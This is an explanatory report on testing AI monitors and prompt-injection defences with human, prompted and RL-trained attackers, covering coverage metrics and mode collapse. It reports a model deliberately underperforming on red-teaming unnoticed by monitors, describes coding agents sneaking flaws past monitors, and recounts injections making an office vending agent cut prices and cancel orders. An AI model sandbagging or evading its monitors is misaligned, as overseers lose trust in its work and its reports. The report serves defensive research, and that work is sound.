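People cannot easily match an agent's speed or its number of copies. The agent ARTEMIS ran up to eight assistants in parallel and sent one to investigate as soon as a scan found something interesting, whereas a person had to choose what to follow. A few engineers can write some sabotaged code changes in a week, but they cannot easily test an attack in which a thousand copies of an agent each make one small, harmless-looking change. Copies of the same model may also arrive at the same plan without communicating, while the engineers would have to agree on one.

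An agent may also reason in ways that people do not. Ten professionals failed to break into the old server because they all relied on browsers, and a monitor could have a similar gap that no person would think to look for. If the monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, a person playing the agent has to invent it. The monitor might then catch the attack only because the invented reasoning does not sound like the agent's.

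As models overtake people at more of the relevant skills, a human red team's failure to get past the monitor becomes weaker evidence that the monitor works. The team's success matters only if the agent could do the same thing. For example, if an engineer gets a flaw past the monitor by drawing on ten years' knowledge of the company's software, the developer should check whether the agent has that knowledge or could acquire it.

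A tester can avoid much of this problem by having people devise the strategies and a model carry them out. The attacks then have the model's speed and natural style, and many copies can run at once. Lin and colleagues did something close to this when they gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint. Lin and colleagues conclude that it mainly had trouble recognising the vulnerabilities, not exploiting them. For one of the four, however, it needed the most detailed hint, so people had already done much of the work of finding that vulnerability.

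This arrangement still misses strategies that only a model would think of. It also depends on the model trying its best. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that the model deliberately underperformed on some safety research, including red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to notice. A tester can guard against this by including some weaknesses that people have already exploited. If the model has the skill to exploit them and knows the strategy but still fails, the tester has reason to doubt that its other failures are genuine.

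## Models prompted or trained to attack

A learned attacker picks its own tactics, as a human red team does, and a developer can run it overnight and rerun it after every change to a safeguard. Its strength depends on the underlying model, its instructions, the feedback it gets, and whether anyone has trained it to attack. Changing just one of these can turn an attacker that never succeeds into one that usually does.

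### What makes a prompted attacker stronger

The simplest way to improve an attacker is to allow it more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the attacker is 16 agents running on the same model. Each agent can try 20 injections on the target and see its responses, and the agents share notes and a leaderboard of the best attacks so far. They try to make the target do something unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. These actions need not be harmful, so the target can't resist merely by spotting something dangerous. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the swarm succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320.

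Extra attempts help an attacker more if it can learn from earlier ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a prompted attacker to use the same number of queries. In the first, the attacker made each attempt without knowing how the others had gone. In the second, it saw the target's response to each attack before writing the next. The second method succeeded on more test cases, and its lead grew with the number of queries. An attacker that can't see the target's responses may keep repeating a mistake that it would have corrected after seeing a single response.

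More detailed feedback can help an attacker further. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, the swarm succeeded in 27% of scenarios when the attacker could not see the target's reasoning and in 39% when it could. The same attacker's success rate rose from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon, but by only 2 percentage points against two older targets. A monitor that returns its reasons for blocking a coding agent's change may give the agent similar help.

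Memory also matters. Each agent in the swarm keeps a record of its own failed attempts during a search. The swarm can also store strategies that have worked and use them in later scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of scenarios in which it succeeded within 150 queries was:

| Attacker | No stored strategies | Fixed list from earlier tests | Starts with none, adds each success |
|---|---|---|---|
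| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The fixed list tripled the weaker attacker's success rate and made almost no difference to the stronger one. Both did best when they could add their own successes as they went. The 95% is an average over a run in which the attacker kept learning, so a shorter run might have given a lower figure. A real attacker who keeps notes would also improve this way, but a tester comparing two defences should start the attacker with the same memory each time.

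An attacker can also have a memory without getting live feedback. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attacker that works out strategies from the results of earlier attacks, then gets one try at each new case and learns nothing from the outcome. A coding agent that has read about past attempts to fool the monitor, and that loses its access after one failure, would be in much the same position.

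An attacker with only one try also has to choose well among its own ideas. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the judge that two jailbreak attackers used to rate their own attempts. A better judge made the top-rated attempt more likely to work, but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 25 attempts would work. A tester who simulates a one-try agent therefore needs a good judge inside the attacker, as well as one to score the test.

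### Training by reinforcement learning

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues set out the basic arrangement for a trained attacker, in which one language model writes attacks, a target responds, and a third program picks out the successes. The simplest version only generates many attacks and keeps those that worked, while others use the results to train the attacker, according to *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026). In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), Tan, Yu and colleagues credit the early work with showing that automation was feasible, but say its attacks lacked variety and took too many queries.

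Most recent trained attackers use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. To train an attacker against the monitor for coding agents, a tester would repeat these steps many thousands of times:

1. The tester gives the attacker a goal, such as getting a security flaw past the monitor, and a coding task in which to pursue it.
2. The attacker proposes an attack, in this case a code change that contains the flaw.
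3. A program or another model checks that the attack is valid. A change that contains no real flaw, or that tampers with the monitor's logs when the threat model forbids this, earns nothing.
4. The monitor reviews the change and either flags it or lets it through.
5. A judge turns the outcome into a reward, for instance 1 for a flaw that gets through and 0 for one that does not.
6. The training program adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

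A common method has the attacker write a group of attacks on the same task and compares their rewards. Each attack gets a score, called its advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two attacks out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training moves the attacker towards whatever the two successful attacks had in common.

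The choice of reward affects what the attacker learns. Padmakumar and colleagues got their best results with a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output so badly formatted that it contained no usable attack. In early experiments, an attacker trained on a single goal with a simple detector as the judge wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited quirks of the detector. They saw little of this when they trained on many goals and had a language model judge attacks by criteria written for each goal.

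### When every attempt fails

If all eight attacks in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call this the cold-start problem. If each attack has an independent chance *s* of success, the probability that a group of *K* attacks contains at least one success and one failure is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

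The chance that at least one attack in a group of eight succeeds is 57% if one attack in ten succeeds on average, but only 0.8% if one in a thousand does. A new attacker may therefore train against a strong target for a long time with nothing to learn from.

Yin and colleagues met this problem when they trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to attack Luna and Terra, two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Two existing training methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, produced attackers that never succeeded. Yin and colleagues then kept PISmith but trained the attacker on a series of increasingly resistant targets. The table gives the share of test cases in which at least one of ten injections worked:

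| Training targets, in order | Tested on Luna | Tested on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under test | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The attacker learned to defeat GPT-4o-mini, an easy first target, but Luna blocked nearly all of the attacks it had learned, so the attacker still got almost no reward. Yin and colleagues recommend a quick check before each stage, in which the tester freezes the attacker, tries it on the next target, and moves on only if it succeeds at least occasionally.

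A tester who had trained an attacker directly against Terra would have measured a success rate of 0%. The attacker would have learned nothing about Terra, so this result would have been weaker evidence of security than it looked. The tester should be able to spot the problem in the training record, because the reward stays at zero throughout. To train an attacker against a strong monitor, a developer could start with an older or deliberately weakened version of that monitor.

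### Self-play

An attacker also stops learning if all its attacks succeed, since the rewards are again identical. Self-play deals with this by training the attacker and the defender together. When an attack works, the defender trains against it, and the attacker then has to find another.

In Wallace and colleagues' version, the attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that achieves its goal. The defender earns one only if it both resists the attack and completes the user's original task, since otherwise it could win by refusing to do anything. The attacker can test ideas on the defender before it submits a final attack, and only the final attack counts.

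During one long run, the attack success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist an approach and rose when the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues also saved copies of both models at different stages and played them against each other. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so they had not forgotten old skills while learning to beat the latest opponent.

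Tan and colleagues train the judge as well, because an attacker may learn to exploit a fixed one. They update the attacker, defender and judge in turn. After 16 rounds, their largest attacker's success rate had risen from 21.8% to 67.8% against one open model and from 13% to 32% against another. A separate model, GPT-5.2, scored these attacks, which is important because three models trained together could all come to misclassify harm in the same way.

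The defenders an attacker trains against affect how well it generalizes. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became better against the defender it trained on but worse against others. It was also more prone to mode collapse, in which an attacker keeps repeating one successful technique. Self-play against a single defender often led to the same narrowing.

Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by using many defenders with different strengths. In one experiment, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks that had worked on each one against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they take as a sign that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses. The result is also a reason not to rely on replaying such an attacker's earlier successful attacks to test a new safeguard.

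A developer could use self-play to improve a monitor, but would then need an attacker other than its training partner to test the result.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the largest published example of self-play for safety. OpenAI uses it only internally, to find weaknesses in its models and to produce attacks for training them. It mainly attacks through prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations, and images.

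GPT-Red's threat model allows it to alter only a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files. It may not change privileged material, such as the file containing the user's standing instructions to the agent. It typically receives the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can send the defender a limited number of test queries and sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did in response. Often it also receives the probabilities that the defender assigned to each word or word fragment, which most outside attackers would not have. Programs and other models reject attacks that break the rules.

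GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. It trained against a range of earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself, on tasks such as browsing, reading email and writing code. This training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 production models. Wallace and colleagues made most of the training environments by adding attack points to tasks that OpenAI already used to train ordinary skills, so the attacker's training can expand with the range of work the models do.

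To see what the training added, Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks that were not in the training set. The target was a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could choose which task to try next and use what it learned on one task in another. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. They ran each attacker three times from a fresh start, which gives some protection against a lucky run. But because a discovery on one task could help with the next, the results for each attacker are three linked sets of ten rather than thirty independent trials.

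GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This is only one system, but it shows that an attacker can use a good copy of a target to develop an attack that works on the original. A coding agent might do the same with a copy of its monitor.

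### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios from the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues had reported earlier in the year. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. In the competition, at least one person broke even the most resistant model in 35% of the main scenarios, so the 13% is probably not the share of scenarios in which any participant broke GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues say they are comparing average success rates, so the 13% may be the average for individual human attacks, which would be a poor measure of how well the best participants did.

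The attackers also worked under different conditions. The competition's participants did not know which model they were attacking, and they split their effort across many models and scenarios as they competed for prizes. GPT-Red attacked one known model on OpenAI's own copy of the competition and had a tool for testing its ideas.

Access to the defender explains part of GPT-Red's advantage over the human attackers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender first. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries, so its training helped too. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a fairer measure of that training than the comparison with people.

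OpenAI also built the attacker, the defender and the copy of the competition. The result could still be right, and a developer has good reason to want a strong attacker for its own use. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot rerun the test with a different target or give people the same tools.

The result is good evidence that GPT-Red can find many attacks that an average human attempt would miss. Wallace and colleagues say it does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not tried. This test left little room for such discoveries because its scenarios and goals were fixed in advance.

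### GPT-5.6 against stored and live attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found it was a grading error. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 live in the same scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded.

A tester with only the stored attacks would have measured a success rate of zero. The live success rate is an average over attempts, so an attacker who kept trying might succeed in a larger share of scenarios. But the test left out the extra protections in OpenAI's products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

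Other results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, a third model in the family, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on one difficult class of direct injection that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, but its failure rate of about 4% is about eighty times the 0.05% figure.

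For indirect prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some sets of tasks and all agentic coding tasks for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. Its training therefore helped with unfamiliar attacks and tasks, but left far more weaknesses than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.

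All these live attacks came from GPT-Red, which had supplied GPT-5.6's training data. Yin and colleagues provide a useful check from outside OpenAI, having tested Luna and Terra with a small open model unrelated to GPT-Red. Their attacker broke 93.8% of test cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra within ten attempts. They did not test Sol, and they used a different benchmark, so their results do not contradict OpenAI's. But the results show that a model family trained against one very strong attacker can still be vulnerable to a much smaller one with different training.

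OpenAI also used more than one kind of attacker. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, it reports using expert human testers, outside groups, and an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years of computing on one chip.

### Goals and targets outside the training set

A trained attacker is much more useful if it can pursue goals it was not trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on one set of harmful goals and tested it on another. They described each new goal in ordinary language and scored the attacks with detection programs they had not used in training.

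Training raised the attacker's average success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the goals it had trained on, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals. Another version reached 37.8% on the new goals, although it had done less well on the training goals. The attackers had learned something general, but most of the improvement was specific to the training goals. For some new goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then declined while results on the training goals kept improving, so a tester who looked only at the training goals would have kept training for too long.

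Yin and colleagues' attacker performed better after changes, but it was tested on new targets and tasks, not on a wholly different kind of attack. They trained it only on tasks involving the software platform GitHub. Within ten attempts on Terra, it broke 58.3% of GitHub test cases, 45.0% of daily-life cases and 31.7% of shopping cases. Without more training, it also broke between 21.8% and 95.4% of test cases on six models it had never attacked, including 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna.

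The trained attacker was also a good starting point for further training. Its success rate within ten attempts on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose from 35.5% to 82.3% after it was trained on that model. The improved attacker then broke 73.9% of test cases on version 1.3, which Meta had reported was better at resisting prompt injection. A developer who keeps an attacker and retrains it after each update may therefore avoid solving the cold-start problem again.

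Prompted attackers can overfit too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports a search for a single injection that would work on many tasks. The resulting attacks on GPT-5 worked on new combinations of tasks in the three environments used for the search, but never in a fourth environment.

AI control tests should therefore cover each kind of harm that matters. An attacker trained only to hide security flaws may be poor at disguising a faked test result. If it fails to disguise one, the developer learns very little about whether the monitor would catch an agent that is good at it.

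### The capability gap

More capable models are usually better attackers but also tend to be harder targets. Panfilov and colleagues tested over 600 pairings of attacker and target to see how these effects combine. They gave models four jailbreak methods that imitate human tactics and counted a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

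For most targets, the success rate depended on the gap between the two models' scores. Panfilov and colleagues put both the scores and the success rate on the logit scale, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The median trend across targets was then

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

According to this formula, an attacker that scores 60% will succeed about 65% of the time against a target that scores 40%. If the two swap roles, the rate is about 10%. If both have the same score, it is about 31%. So if a developer keeps using the same attacker while its models improve, the success rate will fall even if nobody has improved the models' safeguards.

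Panfilov and colleagues also used the trend to predict that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve. They represented a person by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, and the formula gives a success rate of about 11% against a target that scores 95%. But their best AI attacker scored only about 62%, so the prediction goes well beyond their data. An exam score may also be a poor measure of a person's skill at attacking models. In addition, people can reuse a trick from one task on the next, which the four methods did not allow.

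Safety training can matter as much as capability in how hard a model is to break. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores on social-science questions than with their scores on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be part of the skill, but note that the correlation does not prove this.

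Newer experiments with prompt injection show a similar pattern. Within 150 queries, the swarm succeeded in 24% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash when it ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and in 66% when it ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the three weaker Gemini attackers never succeeded, while Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A tester using any of those three would have seen no sign that the target was vulnerable.

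The attacker's capability seems to matter more when the attack is harder. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised the success rate against GPT-5 from 2.8% to 4.5% when each injection had to work on only one task. When one injection had to work on many tasks, the rate rose from 0.4% to 4.7%.

Training can overcome a large gap in capability. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their trend might not hold for a weak model trained to attack, and Yin and colleagues' results support this warning. Before training, Qwen3-4B never succeeded against Luna or Terra, as expected of a small model facing much more capable ones, but after training it often did. A general capability score is therefore a reasonable guide to the strength of a prompted attacker, but it can badly underestimate a trained one.

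A developer who tests a monitor should use an attacker at least as capable as the agent the monitor will watch. If the developer has only a weaker model, training it to attack may make up some of the difference. The deployed agent may also have learned relevant skills during its ordinary training, such as writing code that reviewers accept, so the developer can't assume it will perform like an untrained attacker.

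### Refusals and poor instructions

Safety training makes many models less likely to attack when asked. When GPT-5-mini acted as the attacker in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 37% of searches ended with an empty attack and another 10% with a written refusal. It also sometimes wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. Counting all of these as failed attacks would overstate how well the defence works.

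Clearer instructions about the purpose of the test, along with changes to the scoring, reduced empty attacks to 2% of searches. Written refusals rose to 21%, but the share of searches that ended without a real attack fell from about 47% to 23%.

Refusals also complicate comparisons between attackers. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini, so some of its advantage may have come from willingness rather than skill. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by first giving all 22 of their attackers extra training to remove refusals. Such models are dangerous, so developers have to restrict access to them. Padmakumar and colleagues started with an ordinary safety-trained model and still got an effective attacker, because their training rewarded it for attacking.

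A willing attacker can also fail because its instructions are wrong. Padmakumar and colleagues had another model turn each goal into detailed instructions. For some goals, the instructions changed the meaning so much that the attacker attempted something the judge did not count as success. The success rate for those goals was zero both before and after training.

Too small a budget can have the same effect. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes a simplified version of a published trained attacker, limited to at most 100 runs against two browser agents. The paper says the outcome is not evidence that trained attackers cannot succeed against these models, since the full version learns across tasks and makes far more queries.

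Testers can catch many of these problems by reading a sample of the failed attacks. They should report refusals, empty outputs and attacks on the wrong goal separately from valid attacks that the defence stopped. If half of an attacker's 200 attempts against a monitor were refusals, only the other 100 tested it.

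## How much of the attack space a test covers

A test's coverage is the share of relevantly different attacks that it includes. Developers need to know the coverage to interpret a low attack success rate, because a test can't reveal a weakness to an attack it doesn't include. They also need it to learn from a high rate, because an attacker that gets past a monitor a thousand times may have found many weaknesses or used the same one every time.

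### Goals, access points, techniques and wordings

Attacks can differ in goal, access point, technique and wording, and a test may cover each of these well or badly. The goal is what the attacker wants to happen. The access point is where the attacker can place something the target will read or run. The technique is how the attack gets the target to comply, and the wording is the exact text or code.

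| | Prompt injection against an assistant | Sabotage by a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Steal files; send money | Add a security flaw; fake a test result |
| Access point | An email; a web page; a tool's description | Source code; a configuration file |
| Technique | Pose as the user; pose as a routine step in the task | Bury the flaw in a large change; give a false reason for it |
| Wording | The phrasing of the request | Variable names; the text of comments |

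Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, covered goals unusually well. They derived over 4,000 malicious goals from more than 300 categories of risk, many taken from regulations and companies' policies. When they gave agents these goals as plain requests, almost all the agents refused, and the success rate was close to zero. When they used attacks developed by an automated red-teamer, direct misuse succeeded in 27% to 60% of tasks, depending on the agent. A tester who tried every goal but only made plain requests would have concluded that the agents were safe.

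Injections also succeeded more often when they were hidden in tool descriptions, or in the packages of instructions that agents load as "skills", than when they were in ordinary data such as emails. AgentDojo's attacks appear only in the data that tools return, so a good AgentDojo score is weak evidence that an agent resists injections in tool descriptions or skills.

Techniques are harder to count because researchers have no agreed list of them. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a recent classification of prompt injections with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classification sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the goal or access point. According to earlier work with this classification, the usual benchmarks for testing agent defences include only two to four of the six classes.

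AutoPI is a prompted attacker that writes one injection for every sub-technique in each scenario, then revises those that fail. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, it made over 90% of the techniques work at least once. No other attacker in the comparison exceeded 65%. But AutoPI searches with the same list of techniques that Damianakis and Psounis use to score it, which gives it an advantage over attackers that were not given the list.

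Damianakis and Psounis count a technique as covered only if it succeeds. This suits a developer collecting attacks for training, but even a thorough test would have zero coverage if the safeguard stopped every attack. A tester deciding whether to trust a safeguard should therefore report which techniques the attacker tried as well as which ones worked.

Trying a technique once or twice is not enough to cover it. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which an adaptive attacker with a free choice of techniques broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to a single family of techniques broke it in 64%. The first attacker could also have used that family but had not explored it fully.

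### What a count of successes leaves out

Each successful attack adds one to the count, even if it differs from the last by a single word, so neither the count nor the success rate measures any of the four kinds of coverage.

*ASPIRE* (2026), a system for automated red teaming, sorts its successful attacks by the harm done, the method of injection, and the place where the injection appeared. Damianakis and Psounis report that a version of the search that only exploited known weaknesses succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A version that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81. A developer who chose the attacker with the higher success rate would have found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities.

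Success rates can also mislead developers who are comparing defences. In the same experiments, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting, but MELON removed the largest share of distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8%, compared with 12.5% for PIGuard and 7.3% for Spotlighting. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

High variety doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. *OpenRT* (2026) compares jailbreak methods and scores how much their prompts vary. One method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a variety score of only 0.174, while another with high variety succeeded 11.0% of the time. Varied attacks that rarely work are a poor test of any technique, so a tester has to look at both success rate and variety.

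To summarise variety in one number, a tester can use the Gini-Simpson index, one of two measures in *ASPIRE*. It is the chance that two successes drawn at random are of different kinds:

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

Here *p*ₖ is the share of successes that belong to kind *k*. Suppose two attackers each succeed 100 times and each use four techniques. The first attacker's successes are split evenly among the four, so *D* is 75%. The second succeeds 97 times with one technique and once with each of the others, so *D* is about 6%. The two attackers would look equally varied in a list of the techniques they used.

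### How training narrows an attacker

A trained attacker earns the same reward for repeating an old technique as for finding a new one, and repeating is easier. Many trained attackers therefore keep rewording a technique that works, a problem known as mode collapse.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked how varied an attacker's attacks were over three training runs. In each run, a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained against a smaller defender that was also learning. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured how much the attacks for the same request differed. By the end, the attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, while the success rate of their first attempts against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

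None of the three runs met Tava's standard for a clear loss of variety after four or eight rounds, but all of them did after twelve. In two runs, variety increased at first. A tester who checks variety only early in training may therefore miss the problem. Tava's measure compares whole texts, so it can't distinguish a loss of techniques from a loss of wordings.

### The PIPETTE study

Mode collapse matters for defence because developers retrain their models on the attacks they find. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers trained with RL-Hammer and PISmith to test whether the attacker that succeeds most often also provides the best training material.

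Both attackers targeted the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each set of attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks not used in the training. One was a fixed script, and the other two revised their injections over about 250 attempts.

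The strongest of the three attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's larger set in 47.5% of test tasks and the model trained on RL-Hammer's smaller set in 27.5%.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that there were only 40 test tasks, so the difference is between 19 hijacked tasks and 11. He and his colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the original Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe known weak spots and are little guide to how often an attack would succeed in general.

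The study repeated the comparison with a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second way of retraining, in which the model imitates correct behaviour. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups and the stronger one, by a single task, in the fourth. Outside the first setup, the gap was at most two tasks. These results are good evidence that more successful attacks need not produce a better defence, but weak evidence that they usually produce a worse one.

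To find out whether the attackers were repeating themselves, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, without the task details. A program condensed these descriptions into a list of recurring techniques. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks.

The score measures how well an attacker's catalogue explains unfamiliar attacks, so it should keep rising if the attacker keeps finding new techniques. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages, even as its collection of working attacks grew.

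He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the model's ratings against human judgement, and that poor coverage may not be the only reason for the weaker defence. Damianakis and Psounis cite another experiment that supports the same conclusion. After its researchers added learned attacks to a model's training, with the attacks clustered around two templates, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

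### Rewarding new techniques

RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage varied attacks, but their measures depend on wording. RL-Hammer can reward an attacker for using different words from its other attacks, or for text that a language model represents differently. RL-Hammer reports that the attacker could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same technique. PISmith gives a bonus for less predictable word choices, but shrinks it once the attacker succeeds often, which is when the attacker has the most incentive to repeat itself.

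Comparing whole texts also works poorly because much of the difference between them comes from names, addresses and account numbers. The same trick may look new just because it mentions a different bank account.

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, rewards new techniques instead. In addition to the usual reward for success, the attacker earns

*r* = *s* × (1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is how fully the catalogue of known techniques explains it. A working attack with an *E* of 0.75 earns 0.25, and one with an *E* of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker can't profit from novel nonsense.

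PIPETTE rebuilds the catalogue every 25 training steps. If the catalogue never changed, the attacker could find one new technique and collect the reward for it indefinitely. PIPETTE also keeps old entries when it adds new ones, because otherwise the attacker could return to a dropped technique.

The attacks from PIPETTE produced the best defence in every setup. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the strongest unfamiliar attack hijacked after retraining:

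| Model and method of retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PIPETTE also collected the most working attacks of the three (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), so the table doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Retraining on samples of equal size from the three sets would be a fairer test.

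The final version of PIPETTE adds its own method of retraining. On three models, the two adaptive attacks then succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. He et al. assume a defence-adaptive attacker, but both attacks were only iterative-adaptive and used no instructions written for PIPETTE.

An attacker might learn to game this reward as well. Because *E* depends on a language model's judgement, the attacker could learn to write familiar attacks that the model mistakes for new ones. A developer should have people read a sample of the supposedly new techniques before relying on the reward.

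### Estimating the chance of a new kind

A tester who sorts a collection of attacks by technique can estimate how much the attacker has left to find. The method comes from ecology, where researchers use a sample of insects to estimate how many species they have missed. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to look for bugs.

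Let *n* be the number of finds and *f*₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them. The chance that the next find is of a new kind is then about

*f*₁ / *n*

This is the Good-Turing estimator. According to *STADS* (2018), an earlier paper by Böhme, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. To see why it works, we can draw one of the *n* finds at random and treat it as the latest. It would have been new only if no other find was of its kind, and the chance of drawing such a find is *f*₁/*n*.

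The same result follows from the probabilities. If each find has probability *p*ᵢ of being of kind *i*, the chance that the next find after *n* finds is of a new kind is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The expected value of *f*₁/*n* is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same when *n* is large.

Suppose an attacker has beaten a monitor 7,000 times, and seven of its techniques appear only once among those successes. The chance that its next success uses a new technique is about 7/7,000, or 0.1%. If another attacker has 200 successes and 20 techniques that appear only once, the chance is about 20/200, or 10%. The first attacker would need about a thousand more successes to find a new technique, and the second only about ten. The developer is therefore likely to learn more by spending more time with the second attacker, even though it has far fewer successes.

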